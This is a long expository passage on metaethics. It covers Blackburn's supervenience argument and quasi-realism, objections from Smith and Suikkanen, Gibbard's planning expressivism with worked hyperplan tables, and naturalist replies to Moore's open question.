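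### The supervenience argument

Blackburn's best-known argument against realism joins Moore's observation to supervenience, which Hare had brought into the discussion of moral language. He published it in 1971 and restated it in the 1980s. The argument concerns natural features, which here include psychological ones, and it runs as follows:

1. Anyone competent with moral words accepts that two things alike in all natural respects must get the same moral verdict.
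2. No natural description, however full, entails a particular moral verdict by its meaning.
3. So, as far as meaning goes, an act that fits a given natural description might be wrong, and it might be permissible.
4. But by step 1, it cannot be that two acts fit the same complete natural description and only one of them is wrong.
5. If moral judgments described a further layer of facts, nothing would explain why those facts could go either way but could never be mixed.
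6. If moral judgments are responses that guide choice among things by their natural features, there is an explanation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* illustrates the first four steps with someone who breaks a promise because doing so will produce the most happiness. A utilitarian calls the act right, a follower of Kant calls it wrong, and neither misuses the word. But nobody can say that one such act was right and another wrong if the two were alike in every natural respect. In *Spreading the Word*, Blackburn compares the realist's position to a world where two sorts of people are banned from ever travelling to the same place, and nobody can give a reason for the ban. He calls this a ban on "mixed worlds".

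His own explanation starts from the purpose of moral judgment, which is to guide choices. If someone approved of one act and disapproved of another exactly like it, she would have no way to tell acceptable acts from unacceptable ones, so her attitudes could not guide her choices. The 1971 paper also argues, much as Hare does about the replica picture, that anyone who admires one thing but not another he believes to be exactly like it did not admire the first for its natural features, and has mistaken a whim for a moral opinion.

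Realists may say that beliefs are limited in the same way, since a person who thinks an act wrong because it is cruel must think the same of any act just like it. Blackburn replied that this limits what people can consistently believe, but doesn't explain why acts that are exactly alike must in fact be alike morally. Expressivists only have to explain the limit on people's attitudes.

### How realists answer it

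The philosopher James Dreier argued in 1992 that the strength of Blackburn's argument depends on the kind of realism it is used against. Some naturalists think a long enough analysis would yield a definition of "right" in natural terms. They reject step 2, and Dreier thinks Blackburn begs the question against them. These naturalists still have to explain why people would keep asking Moore's question even after the correct definition was stated.

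Other naturalists can accept the first two steps. Suppose the meaning of "good" guarantees that goodness is some natural property but doesn't tell us which. Then things alike in all natural respects must be alike in goodness, because goodness is one of those respects. Yet no natural description will entail by meaning that a thing is good. In *Blackburn's Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism*, Noonan illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who used "Julius" as a name for whoever invented the zip. The inventor was Whitcomb L. Judson. Someone may know that Judson was among a woman's acquaintances without being able to tell, from the meaning of the words, that she knew Julius. But anyone who understands "Julius" can see that if two women had exactly the same acquaintances, either both knew Julius or neither did. Noonan suggests that "virtue" works the same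 way. It names whatever natural quality of character in fact gives us, as observers, a pleasing feeling of approval. David Hume thought this was the quality of being useful or agreeable to oneself or others, but we would have to find that out by investigation.

This reproduces the pattern that Blackburn said a realist could not explain. The weak point is the word "us". Noonan imagines talking to a reincarnated medieval samurai who says that honour killing is not wrong. If the samurai's "us" is a different group from Noonan's, Noonan accepts that the two may not really disagree. Hare found this result absurd in the case of the missionary and the cannibals. Blackburn can say that Noonan and the samurai disagree because they hold opposed attitudes to honour killing.

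Another reply is that the moral verdict on a given kind of act cannot vary from one possible world to another. Blackburn supposed that it can, as long as it is uniform within each world, and Sydney Shoemaker objected that Blackburn "is trying to explain a non-fact". Dreier extended Hare's point about St Francis to merely possible people. We think there couldn't have been a person just like St Francis in every natural respect who was not good. If so, whatever makes a man good does so in every possible world, though the meaning of "good" doesn't reveal what it is. Noonan replies that this affects only the later versions of Blackburn's argument. In 1971, Blackburn did not mention possible worlds, and asked only why competent speakers can know that there is no moral difference without a natural one, when they cannot work out the verdict from any natural description.

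Some philosophers have questioned Blackburn's own explanation. Consistency is useful if moral judgments are to guide choice, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nick Zangwill and Nicholas Sturgeon doubted that this usefulness can explain why consistency is part of the meaning of moral words. Practical purposes also seem to require consistency only among situations that people might actually face, whereas supervenience covers any situation we can imagine, however remote. Blackburn's 1971 point does better, since it concerns what it is to admire a thing for its features and doesn't rely on usefulness. Gibbard later tried to derive supervenience from consistency among plans. Hattiangadi (2020), in *Moral supervenience*, argues against supervenience itself on the ground that we can conceive of its failing, while *Standing up for supervenience* defends a version of it by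 arguing that denying it has far less plausible consequences.

The argument is strongest against realists who, like Moore, think that moral properties are wholly distinct from natural ones. In his later work, Dreier argues only against them. He asks why natural properties should necessarily bring moral ones with them if the two are distinct in kind. Mendonça, in *Dreier on the supervenience argument against robust realism*, replies that some necessities may have no explanation, and that naturalists have something to explain too. An act can be wrong in indefinitely many ways, so a naturalist has to assume that an endless list of natural properties joined by "or" is itself a natural property. He thinks that an expressivist avoids this problem, because she has to explain only why people must apply two vocabularies in step, and the practical point of moral talk explains that. A realist can choose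 to accept an unexplained necessity. But Moore left goodness unexplained as well, and a theory that explains both the openness of his question and the rule of consistency has an advantage over his.

### Truth and error without moral facts

Blackburn starts from expressivism and tries to earn the right to talk of moral truth and error, a project called quasi-realism. It addresses the worry that if moral judgments are responses, one answer to a moral question might seem as good as another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and Quasi-realism* notes that he invented the term for his own position and often avoided the label "noncognitivist". He accepts that people talk as if wrongness were a property of acts. Lacewing explains that this way of talking is useful because people can coordinate their attitudes more easily by discussing whether an act was wrong than by comparing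 their feelings about it.

In the dialogue, Blackburn considers whether people must give some percentage of their income to charity. If we decide that they must, he says, we think it is true that they must, and if we can't decide, we don't know whether it is true. Once we have decided, there is no further question of truth to settle. He relies on a deflationary theory of truth, on which calling it true that people must give to charity adds nothing to saying that they must.

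Blackburn answers relativism with the same reasoning. Someone who has decided that people ought to give a tenth of their income thinks that anyone who denies it is wrong. A relativist who says that both are right, because we each have "our own truth", has not told anybody whether to give a tenth, and Blackburn calls this a way of evading a decision. So although no fact by itself closes the question, whoever answers it rejects the other answers. People also don't have to answer at random. Blackburn compares moral discussion to choosing a school, where people weigh the points for and against and hope to agree in the end.

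Moral error takes more work to explain. In *Spreading the Word*, Blackburn explains a person's admission that she may be wrong as the thought that a better sensibility than hers might respond differently. "Better" here expresses her own attitudes towards sensibilities that are, for instance, better informed or less biased. A magistrate who suspects that he gives harsher sentences when tired can doubt this afternoon's sentences because he disapproves of letting tiredness affect them. It is harder to explain a person's thought that she might be wrong even after every improvement she can now recognise as one. Blackburn can say that her standards of improvement may need improving too, but whenever she says this she relies on some standard that she accepts at the time.

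Blackburn also has to explain why wrongness doesn't change with our attitudes, since expressivism seems to imply that if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong. He treats this implication as a moral claim and rejects it, because what makes kicking a dog wrong is the dog's pain. Franzén, in *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience*, compares attitudes to a pair of glasses. When we imagine people who don't mind cruelty to dogs, we look at them and the dogs through our own glasses.

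Franzén uses this to repair the explanation of supervenience. Hare had written that a different room might have been nice if his taste had been different, so he could not explain why an exact double of a nice room would be nice in every possible world. But if we judge other possible worlds by our actual attitudes, we will judge anyone there who is exactly like St Francis as we judge St Francis. This answers Shoemaker and Dreier's objection with ideas Blackburn already had. It doesn't explain why competent speakers must judge other worlds by their actual attitudes, which a realist would explain by saying that they are trying to describe the same facts throughout.

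### Smith's question: which desires are moral ones?

People want many things they don't think are good. Michael Smith objected that nothing in *Ruling Passions* distinguishes the desires and aversions that moral judgments express from others. On Blackburn's account, they could be much like an addict's desire for a drug. The addict's desire takes beliefs as input and puts strong pressure on his choices, yet he may think that taking the drug is the worst thing he does.

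Blackburn describes a "staircase of emotional ascent", with simple preferences at the bottom. Someone higher up is hostile to people who don't share her attitude, and higher still she is hostile to people who share it but tolerate those who don't. He also says that a person's values are the concerns he wants to preserve and would contemplate losing only with dismay, so an addict who longs to lose his craving doesn't value the drug. But a football fan may despise supporters of a rival club, despise those who tolerate them, and dread the day when he no longer cares, all without holding the moral opinion that the rival club is wicked. The staircase therefore separates values from cravings better than it separates moral values from other fierce loyalties.

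We could add that a moral attitude is one a person thinks justified. Smith would then ask what it is to think an attitude justified, if that is not a belief. Blackburn takes up a similar question in *Assessing Feelings* (2022), a reply to Gibbard. He argues that people doubt whether many reactions are justified, including ones that are not strictly normative, and that their self-consciousness as social creatures explains these doubts without any special normative state of mind. A man who wonders whether he ought to have laughed at a joke may be imagining how his friends would look at him. This explains how such doubts arise, but it less clearly explains what he is asking, because he might decide that his friends are prigs and that the joke was funny.

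Smith thought that if Blackburn revised his account to identify the right desires, he might as well become a subjectivist and say that moral judgments are beliefs about those desires. This doesn't follow, because we can still distinguish expressing the relevant attitudes from reporting that we have them, as Ayer did. Smith defended this distinction in 2003, when he and Daniel Stoljar argued that people can agree to use a sentence only when they have a certain attitude without agreeing to use it to report that attitude.

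### Suikkanen's argument that the view slides into subjectivism

Smith and Stoljar were answering Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who had argued that expressivism collapses into subjectivism. Jackson and Pettit reasoned that if speakers agree to say "Lying is wrong" only when they believe that they disapprove of lying, then the sentence is true whenever that belief is true. Dreier replied that the conditions for properly using a sentence need not be what the sentence states. In his example, a person can properly say "Open the door!" only if she is in a position to give orders and willing to do so, but nobody can validly infer from "Open the door!" that she has commanded something.

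Suikkanen, in *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism*, accepts such replies and offers an argument that he thinks avoids them. Put in terms of lying, it goes like this:

1. Lying is wrong if and only if I can now correctly use the sentence "Lying is wrong" to make a statement.
2. If expressivism is true, I can correctly use the sentence if and only if I can use it sincerely.
3. I can use it sincerely if and only if I now disapprove of lying.
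4. So, if expressivism is true, lying is wrong if and only if I now disapprove of it.

The same reasoning applies to every other kind of act. The conclusion is weaker than the subjectivism that Ayer rejected, because it doesn't include the claim that moral judgments are about the speaker's attitudes. But it makes the wrongness of lying match one person's present disapproval, which is hard to accept.

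An expressivist will object to step 2 that sincerity isn't enough for correctness. A racist may sincerely say that it is wrong to grant equal rights to minorities, but his statement is false. Suikkanen asks what "false" means here. If it means that the statement fails to match the moral facts, the expressivist has become a realist. If it expresses the expressivist's own support for equal rights, Suikkanen doesn't see how her attitudes could make somebody else's statement incorrect.

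Blackburn has a reply, which depends on what "correctly" means. If it means only "sincerely", step 1 is already the claim that lying is wrong just when I can sincerely call it wrong, and anyone who disapproves of lying whatever people think of it should not accept that. If it means "accurately", step 1 is harmless, but step 2 then implies that my sincere moral statements are never inaccurate, and Blackburn has explained how a person can admit that her own might be inaccurate. When he calls the racist's statement false, he is rejecting it, not claiming that his own attitudes make it false. If asked why he rejects it, he would point to what unequal treatment does to people.

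Suikkanen could answer that this still provides no standard of accuracy except further moral judgments. Blackburn would agree, because he thinks the only standards for moral judgments are moral ones. But Suikkanen points out that Blackburn and Gibbard both accept that a sentence has meaning only if there are norms for using it correctly. If an expressivist must state those norms without using moral words, the only norm she has offered is sincerity, and the argument succeeds. If she may use moral words, she can say that the racist breaks the norms, but she has not yet explained in other terms what those words mean.

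## Gibbard: moral questions as questions about what to do

Allan Gibbard, an American philosopher, tries to explain what moral words mean without using moral words. He starts from planning, which everyone who acts already does, and treats the question of whether an act is right as a question about what to do and how to feel about it. He developed the view in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) and *Thinking How to Live* (2003). The later book contains a formal model for checking, case by case, whether learning a fact settles what to do.

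### What the hedonist and her opponent disagree about

Gibbard (2006), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, singles out one of Moore's arguments as powerful. He calls it the "What's at issue?" argument, and it comes on page 11 of *Principia Ethica*, a few pages before the open question. Moore imagines one man who says that a triangle is a circle and another who says that it is a straight line. If each relies on his own definition of "triangle", neither can show that the other is wrong. The same would be true if a hedonist defined "good" as "pleasant" and her opponent defined it as "desired".

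Gibbard's own example is the claim, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted, that pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. Suppose a dying woman asks whether her son, missing at sea, is alive. A hedonist and her opponent are at the bedside, and both know that he has drowned. They agree that a lie would make the woman's last hours happier and that nobody would ever find out. The hedonist says that it would be better for her to hear the lie. Her opponent says that the truth is worth having even at that price. The argument then runs:

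1. The two agree about every natural fact.
2. They mean the same by their words, and neither has made a mistake in logic.
3. They still disagree.
4. So they are not disagreeing about a natural fact or about what a word means.
5. They are disagreeing about what to want for its own sake, and so about what to do at the bedside.

Moore would accept the first four steps and say that the two disagree about a non-natural property. Gibbard prefers the fifth because we already understand wanting and deciding, and a scientific account of human beings has to include them anyway. Knowing where a lion is, he points out, doesn't help an animal that responds by trying to pet it. We therefore need aims as well as information, and because we have language, we discuss our aims. A biologist could explain how I came to think that I ought to help a stranger, but the explanation wouldn't include the fact that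 I was right. Scientists can thus describe people asking questions that science can't answer, without assuming that anything exists beyond the people and their questions.

### From accepting norms to making plans

In the 1990 book, Gibbard began with disagreement about what is rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners will do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Two people may understand this perfectly and still disagree about whether it is rational to confess. Gibbard proposed, as a first approximation, that to call an act rational is to express one's acceptance of a system of norms that permits it. He then explained moral judgments in terms of judgments about what is rational. An act is wrong, roughly, if it is rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it.

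By 2003 Gibbard was describing the state of mind as planning. People can have conflicting desires without making a mistake, but their plans have to be consistent. Someone can want both to move to Lisbon and to stay in Leeds, but she can't consistently plan to do both. Gibbard thought this demand for consistency could support a logic of plans to match the logic of beliefs. He also introduced the phrase "the thing to do" and stipulated its meaning, so that someone who concludes that fleeing a building is the thing to do has thereby settled on fleeing. His claim that the ordinary word "ought" works in much the same way is a hypothesis, not a stipulation.

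In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) applies the idea to belief. We are warranted in believing the theory of natural selection, but David Hume, who lacked our evidence, would not have been. On this account, someone who says so is roughly expressing a plan to believe the theory given our evidence and not to believe it given Hume's.

Gibbard's account also covers feelings, although he admits that it sounds artificial to talk of planning them. If I resent you for taking a piece of cake I was hoping for, I may reflect that you had as much right to it as I did, and my resentment may fade. I didn't choose to stop resenting you, but my judgment worked much as a plan would. To think an act wrong is to plan, in this extended sense, for the person who does it to feel guilty and for others to feel resentful. Gibbard can therefore explain what Stevenson couldn't, the question of the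 person who lies awake wondering whether it was right to break a promise. She is asking whether to feel guilty about breaking it, and what to do if she is ever in such a position.

### How to explain "okay" without defining it

A shopper who needs one tin of soup may find two identical tins on the shelf. She decides on the left-hand tin but doesn't think she ought to take it, because the other would have been just as good. So thinking an act is okay can't be the same as planning to do it. Gibbard treats "okay" as the more basic word, and says that a person ought to do something if it is okay to do it and not okay not to. An opponent could object that Gibbard must now explain "okay" as the name of a property of acts, and that this would make him a realist.

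Gibbard answers by dividing a decision into two stages. First the shopper forms her preferences among the alternatives. If two or more tie for first, she then has to pick one, or she will be stuck like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay. The judgment about what is okay belongs to the first stage. To believe that it is okay to take the left-hand tin is to rule out preferring any alternative to it.

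Gibbard calls this explanation "oblique" because it describes the state of mind of someone who believes that an act is okay, rather than defining "okay". If he had said that "okay" means "not worse than anything I prefer", he would have been a subjectivist, and a shopper could sensibly ask whether what she prefers is really okay. Yalcin (2022), in *Modeling with Hyperplans*, calls Gibbard's strategy "psychological ascent". We ask what it is for someone to think that Holmes ought to pack, instead of what the world is like if he ought to.

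A cognitivist could also describe what it is to believe that a tomato is red, but would eventually have to mention redness, since the belief represents the tomato as red. Gibbard's description refers only to preferring and ruling out. If it is correct, it explains what someone is doing when she asks whether an act is okay, without giving Moore a definition to test.

### Worlds and complete plans

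Gibbard's model combines what a person believes with what she plans. It contains possible worlds, each a complete way things might be, including who one is and what time it is. It also contains complete plans, which he calls hyperplans. A hyperplan covers every occasion for choice that anyone could conceivably face and permits at least one alternative on each. If it permits only one act on an occasion, it requires that act.

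Nobody has a complete plan, so Gibbard represents an ordinary person's state of mind as the set of pairs (*w*, *h*) she has not ruled out, where *w* is a world and *h* is a complete plan. She rules out pairs because of their worlds when she learns a fact, and because of what their plans require when she decides what to do.

Let H be the set of all complete plans. A descriptive claim that is true in exactly the worlds in D covers D × H, the set of all pairs (*w*, *h*) with *w* in D and *h* in H. The claim "A is the thing to do" covers the pairs in which *h* requires A in *w*. One claim entails another if the second covers every pair that the first covers. So the descriptive claim entails that A is the thing to do only if every plan in H requires A in every world in D.

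A small example shows how this works. Ruth has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, but a band she loves is playing that day. In world 1 the friend has nobody else to help, and keeping the promise gives the most pleasure to everyone concerned. In world 2 the friend's brothers are coming anyway, and breaking it gives the most pleasure. One complete plan is to do whatever gives the most pleasure, and another is to keep one's promises. These make four pairs:

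| | Pleasure plan | Promise plan |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | keep | keep |
| World 2 | break | keep |

Suppose Ruth learns that she is in world 2. She can cross out the top row, and the two remaining pairs are (world 2, pleasure plan), which requires breaking the promise, and (world 2, promise plan), which requires keeping it. She knows all the facts and still has to decide what to do. Suppose instead that she learns she is in world 1. Then both remaining pairs require her to keep the promise. If these were the only two possible plans, the description "keeping the promise gives the most pleasure" would entail that keeping it is the thing to do.

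They are not the only two. A third plan is to do whatever takes the least effort, and going to hear the band takes less effort than carrying boxes:

| | Pleasure plan | Promise plan | Least-effort plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | keep | keep | break |
| World 2 | break | keep | break |

When Ruth learns that she is in world 1, three pairs remain. One of them, (world 1, least-effort plan), requires her to break the promise, so the description no longer entails that keeping it is the thing to do. She may find the least-effort plan contemptible, but she rules it out by deciding against it, not by anything she has learned about the world.

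The tables also show why sameness of meaning is easier to refute than entailment. "Keeping the promise is the thing to do" covers three pairs: both plans that require keeping in world 1, and the promise plan in world 2. A description covers whole rows, because it is about the world and not the plan. No description covers the promise plan in world 2 without also covering the other plans in that row, so none can mean the same as the judgment. This was already true with two plans. One world in which two plans conflict is enough to show that the meanings differ, but to show that a description does not entail the judgment, we need a plan that does not require keeping the promise in a world where the description is true.

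Ruth can also decide before she knows the facts. If she adopts the promise plan, she knows what to do without finding out whether the brothers are coming, but if she adopts the pleasure plan, she has to find out. She might also reject only the pair (world 1, least-effort plan), and so decide to help a friend who has nobody else without deciding whether pleasure or promises matter more. Facts matter to each of these decisions, as they did for Hare and Blackburn, but how they matter depends on the plan.

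Each world includes the facts about what people plan. If Ruth learned from her diary that she has always planned to keep her promises, this would rule out worlds in which she hadn't, but not the pleasure plan, because she can still ask whether to go on planning that way. The model thus distinguishes reporting a plan from adopting one, a distinction that subjectivists miss. Yalcin observes that one of the worlds is the actual one, while there is no "actual hyperplan", so Ruth can discover which row she is in, but there is no such discovery to make about the columns.

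A plan must also cover other people's situations, or the two at the bedside would not be disagreeing. If the hedonist and her opponent each planned only for themselves, they would be like two diners who order different dishes. Gibbard says that a person can plan for the hypothetical case of being someone else, with that person's circumstances and character. When Holmes thinks that Watson ought to pack, he is planning to pack in the case of being in Watson's position. Some philosophers find it implausible that people make such plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ayers (2022) suggests replacing them with a decision that Watson himself pack, on the model of decisions that members of a group make for one another. Either account could use the same pairs.

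### One property and two concepts

Ayer and other early expressivists doubted that "good" stands for any property. Gibbard came to think that it stands for a natural property. He derives this from the model, though it looks like a concession to the naturalists Moore was attacking.

Each complete plan in Ruth's table matches a natural property. If we accept the pleasure plan, the okay acts are those that give the most pleasure. If we accept the promise plan, they are those that break no promise, and if we accept the least-effort plan, they are those that take the least trouble. Most complete plans would be far more complicated, but each sorts acts by their natural features, and we can always describe the acts it permits, if necessary with an endless list.

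*Is Gibbard a Realist?* (Schroeter and Schroeter 2005) uses two of Gibbard's characters to explain how the result extends to ordinary people. The goddess Hera has a complete plan to seek the most pleasure for herself. She is therefore committed to the claim that being okay to do is the same property as giving the agent the most pleasure. Joe has decided only a few things. We can represent his state of mind by all the complete plans he could reach by making further decisions without changing his mind. On each of these plans, some natural property is the property of being okay to do. Joe is committed to whatever holds on all of them, so he is committed to there being such a property. But he isn't committed to any particular one, because the property differs from plan to plan.

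For every complete plan there is a natural property that fits "okay to do", but no single property fits it on every plan. Similarly, every town has a tallest building, but it doesn't follow that one building is the tallest in every town. Accepting a particular identity, such as "being okay to do is giving the most pleasure", means adopting a plan. Everyone who plans is committed to there being a true moral identity claim, but which one is true is a question about what to do.

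Gibbard thinks "okay to do" and some natural description refer to the same property, as "water" and "H2O" refer to the same substance. So he can accept Moore's conclusion that the meanings differ and still reject his conclusion that the properties do. But experiments can't establish the moral identity, because accepting it means deciding how to live. Gibbard similarly says we can ask what natural qualities being good consists in, but the meaning of "good" doesn't settle the answer.

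The result depends on an undemanding idea of what a property is. A plan might permit acts that have nothing in common except that it permits them, and the matching property would then be an endless list joined by "or". Mendonça's doubt about whether such a list is a natural property applies here too, but Gibbard can reply that by "property" he means only whatever a set of acts shares in every possible situation. Naturalists who expect moral properties to explain things, as being H2O explains why water boils, will want a more demanding idea of a property.

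### Why moral differences need natural ones

Supervenience follows from the same reasoning. A person must be able to carry out a plan, so it has to pick out situations by features she could recognise. "Stop if the light is red" is a plan, but a driver can't use "stop if stopping is the thing to do" to decide whether to stop. Hera therefore can't plan to do one thing in one situation and something else in another exactly like it, since she couldn't tell which one she was in. The same is true of every complete plan, and so of every one that Joe could reach. Anyone who plans consistently is therefore committed to supervenience, even if she doesn't know the concept.

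Our shopper might take the left-hand tin on Monday and the right-hand tin on Tuesday, although nothing relevant has changed. This doesn't violate supervenience, because supervenience concerns only the first of the two stages of decision, where she settles what is okay, and on both days she thinks it okay to take either tin.

Gibbard's complete plans cover even the remote situations that caused trouble for Blackburn's explanation, but this is because he built that coverage into the idea of a complete plan. He defends this on the grounds that people need to make contingency plans and can't say in advance which contingencies will matter. A realist could also question whether plans must use only recognisable, non-moral features, since people plan to appoint the best candidate or to be kind. Gibbard has to say that such plans are unfinished until the planner has settled what kindness, for example,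 involves in each case. Plausibly, an appointing committee with no idea what makes a candidate good doesn't yet have a plan it can act on. Even if he is right, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the derivation doesn't show that a cognitivist couldn't explain supervenience equally well.

### Does the model explain openness or assume it?

The least-effort plan stopped a description from entailing a judgment about what to do, and it was in the table because H contains every consistent plan. Someone who believed that "the thing to do" meant "what gives the most pleasure" would say that only the pleasure-maximizing column represents a possible view about what to do, and would delete the rest. Every description of the pleasures involved would then settle what to do. The question is therefore open in the model because of the rule for admitting plans.

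Gibbard's reason for the rule is that people can adopt the least-effort plan and act on it, and other people can disagree with them. A man who lived by it would not have misunderstood what planning is, however little we admired him. As long as the question is what to plan, we have no ground for excluding any consistent answer in advance. The model shows that if ordinary moral questions are questions about what to plan, then no description means the same as a moral judgment. It does not show that they are questions of that kind, but this hypothesis predicts Moore's observation, so the observation is evidence for it.

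Consistency might also exclude more than Gibbard supposes. Some followers of Kant think that anyone who plans at all is committed to respecting other planners. If they are right, the least-effort plan is inconsistent, and some descriptions of how Ruth would be treating her friend do entail what she ought to do. Schroeder (2022), in *Convergence in Plan*, allows that every planner may be implicitly committed to the same answers to some planning questions. He focuses on plans for how to use words, since Gibbard came to think that claims about meaning are themselves normative. He worries that we should expect wide disagreement about planning questions, yet on many such questions there is hardly any.

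Schroeder's solution is that some plans defeat their own purpose. In noughts and crosses, players can choose any strategy, but anyone who doesn't want to lose can see that most strategies are worse than others. So players converge, although no rule obliges them to play well. Similarly, the least-effort plan is consistent, but people who want friends will find that following it loses them their friends, which may be why few adopt it. The meaning of a question can leave it open even if almost everyone who considers it gives the same answer.

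### Does the argument assume that identities are obvious?

The "What's at issue?" argument has a weak point. Gibbard concludes that two people who agree on every natural fact are not disagreeing about a natural property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem with this, using his example of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose being rational is the same property as having some complicated natural feature, but people can understand both terms without seeing this. Then two people could agree that confessing has the feature and disagree about whether it is rational, just as two people might agree that a glass contains H2O and disagree about whether it contains water. They would be disagreeing about a natural property without realising it. The argument seems to depend on property identities being evident to competent speakers, as does Moore's open question.

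Gibbard is in an odd position to make this argument, since he thinks that being okay to do is identical to a natural property, though this isn't evident to people who understand the words. He does have a reply. We can tell the two people who disagree about the glass that H2O fills the lakes and comes out of the tap, and if one of them still doubts that it is water, we would doubt that she knows what "water" means. But the hedonist and her opponent can learn everything there is to know about pleasure, the dying woman and how people have used the word "good", and still disagree without anyone suspecting that one of them doesn't know the word. A naturalist has to say which fact they are still missing.

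The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests another reading, on which the argument is about what a purely factual account of the dispute leaves out. Even if both people are talking about the same natural property, one is for confessing and the other is against it. On this reading the argument no longer requires identities to be obvious. But it does depend on motivational internalism, so it won't persuade an opponent who rejects that view.

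### Whether planning is the right state of mind

In *Thinking How to Live*, Gibbard ties moral judgment very tightly to action. If I think I ought to defy a bully right now, he says, I defy him if I can. People often fail to do what they think they ought to do, which Gibbard explains by saying that they are of more than one mind. If you back down, he writes, "there's a part of you that doesn't really think you ought to". But Schroeter and Schroeter point out that he began, much as Moore did, by asking which claims a competent speaker would find incoherent. "He thinks he ought to stand up to the bully, but he isn't planning to" sounds like an ordinary description of a weak or frightened man. So by the test Gibbard uses against definitions of "good", "ought" does not express planning.

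Yalcin also argues that a person can decide to do something without thinking that he ought to do it. In his example, he decides to walk to the couch, starting with his left foot. He doesn't think that he ought to start with the left, since the right would have done equally well. Gibbard can say that Yalcin chose the left foot out of indifference, but this doesn't remove the problem, because Yalcin has still settled on the left foot while regarding either foot as permissible. A single set of pairs can't represent both, so his decision and his judgment about what is permissible must be different states, even if one influences the other.

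Yalcin proposes keeping the pairs but no longer treating moral judgment as planning. A complete plan would then represent a complete set of views about what is permissible, and holding those views would be a distinct state of mind, neither belief nor intention. Ruth's tables would not change, and no description would mean the same as "keeping the promise is the thing to do". But this weakens the explanation of why the question stays open. Gibbard could say that it is a question about what to do, and everyone knows what it is to wonder about that. On Yalcin's view, we know only that the state of mind is not a belief about how things are, which was the premise in dispute.

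Discussing *Thinking How to Live* in 2006, Philip Pettit argued instead that Gibbard's account of how planners think is compatible with cognitivism, because their conclusions about what to do can themselves be beliefs. A cognitivist can treat the columns of the tables as she treats the rows, as rival accounts of how things are, and say that one of them is correct whatever anybody plans. Ruth could learn which row she is in and still not know which column is correct, so the question would stay open by meaning for the cognitivist too. Gibbard would reply that to call a column correct *is* to adopt it, and that the cognitivist must explain what more she thinks there is to find out. This is a fair challenge, but it concerns how to interpret the model, since the calculations are the same on both views.

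### Whether everyone is talking about the same property

Gibbard thinks that his result about properties gives realists most of what they want. Schroeter and Schroeter disagree, saying that a realist has to show that all competent speakers use "the thing to do" for the same property, and that any speaker's present opinion about it could be false. They test the first requirement with Andy, whose only aim in life is to clasp his hands as much as possible, and who says that an act "is zing" when he plans to do it. On Gibbard's account, Andy's phrase means what "is the thing to do" means to us. If the right acts are in fact those that help human beings to flourish, then Andy's word must stand for promoting human flourishing, although nothing he has ever thought, said or done connects it with that.

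They think it would be more charitable to take Andy's "zing" to stand for maximising hand-clasping. Greta, whose only aim is to count blades of grass, would then mean something else by it. Speakers with different ideas about water all refer to H2O because each of them uses the word for the stuff in the local lakes and rivers. But Gibbard requires only that speakers use "the thing to do" to express their plans, and Andy's and Greta's plans have nothing in common.

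Gibbard holds that disagreement depends partly on how people treat each other. If Hera thinks that Zeus judges badly because he is besotted with glory, and not merely because he isn't Hera, she treats him as someone who could be right or wrong about the same question. The Schroeters reply that this explains why Hera will *say* that she and Zeus are talking about the same property, but not how they could be. Each takes everyone's words to stand for the property that he or she favours.

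They press the second requirement in the same way. Hera can say that Zeus's opinions don't make an act right, but to say that her own present opinions might be false, she needs a standard that her present plans don't determine. Gibbard can allow that she might plan differently in better conditions for judgment. But Lenman reports in *Reconciling Our Aims* that Gibbard thinks the question of which conditions are ideal is itself a planning question. Hera can therefore doubt her plans only by relying on her other plans. Blackburn's account of moral error has the same limit.

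The Schroeters have good reason to say that Gibbard is not a realist, but their alternative reading of Andy is hard to accept. If his word stands for hand-clasping and Greta's for grass-counting, both speak truly and have nothing to argue about, even if they are chained together and must settle how to spend the day. Hare thought it absurd to say this of the missionary and the cannibals. The neutral theory the Schroeters ask for would start from facts about speakers and work out which natural property "the thing to do" stands for, so anyone who knew the theory and the facts could deduce what to do. A naturalist may welcome this and say that the question was open only because people hadn't finished the investigation, but Gibbard's opponents at the bedside had finished it and still disagreed about whether to tell the dying woman the truth.

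## Whether rival theories explain the openness as well

The expressivist argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how well other theories explain the same observation. Expressivism predicts that, whatever description replaces X, the meanings of the words will leave "Are X things good?" open for everyone who understands them, even as they learn more about X things. Rival theories predict other patterns.

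### A definition too complicated to notice

Moore assumed that competent speakers can recognise a correct definition on reflection. This leads to the paradox of analysis, that no definition can be both correct and informative, because a correct one would tell speakers nothing new. Pigden observes that Moore knew of the paradox and never solved it, although analysing concepts was central to his work. Anyone who thinks a definition can be both correct and informative must accept that competent speakers can fail to recognise a correct one. "Good" might then have a definition that nobody has recognised yet.

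In 1989 David Lewis proposed a successor to Russell's definition, on which the things of value are those we would desire to desire under ideal conditions. On the theory that Frank Jackson developed in the 1990s, partly with Philip Pettit, "right" stands for whichever property would make true as many as possible of the moral platitudes that people would accept after ideal reflection. One such platitude might be that it isn't right to attack a passer-by to test a sword. Brooks (2019), in *General Arguments against Ethical Naturalism*, explains how speakers could fail to recognize that such a definition is correct. Knowing what a word means may consist in a pattern of use that the speaker can't put into words, just as most people use "a" and "the" correctly without being able to state the rule.

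If this is right, the question should feel open to nearly everyone at first, even for the correct definition, but the feeling should fade as people think the definition through. So far it hasn't faded for any proposed definition, and Pigden has elsewhere treated this record as inductive evidence that no definition will work. Brooks, following Stephen Finlay, replies that naturalists expect at most one of the indefinitely many possible questions to be closed, so a long run of open ones is unsurprising. He adds that philosophers have done no better at defining "knowledge" and dispute even "bachelor", since it is unclear whether a widower or a clergyman counts.

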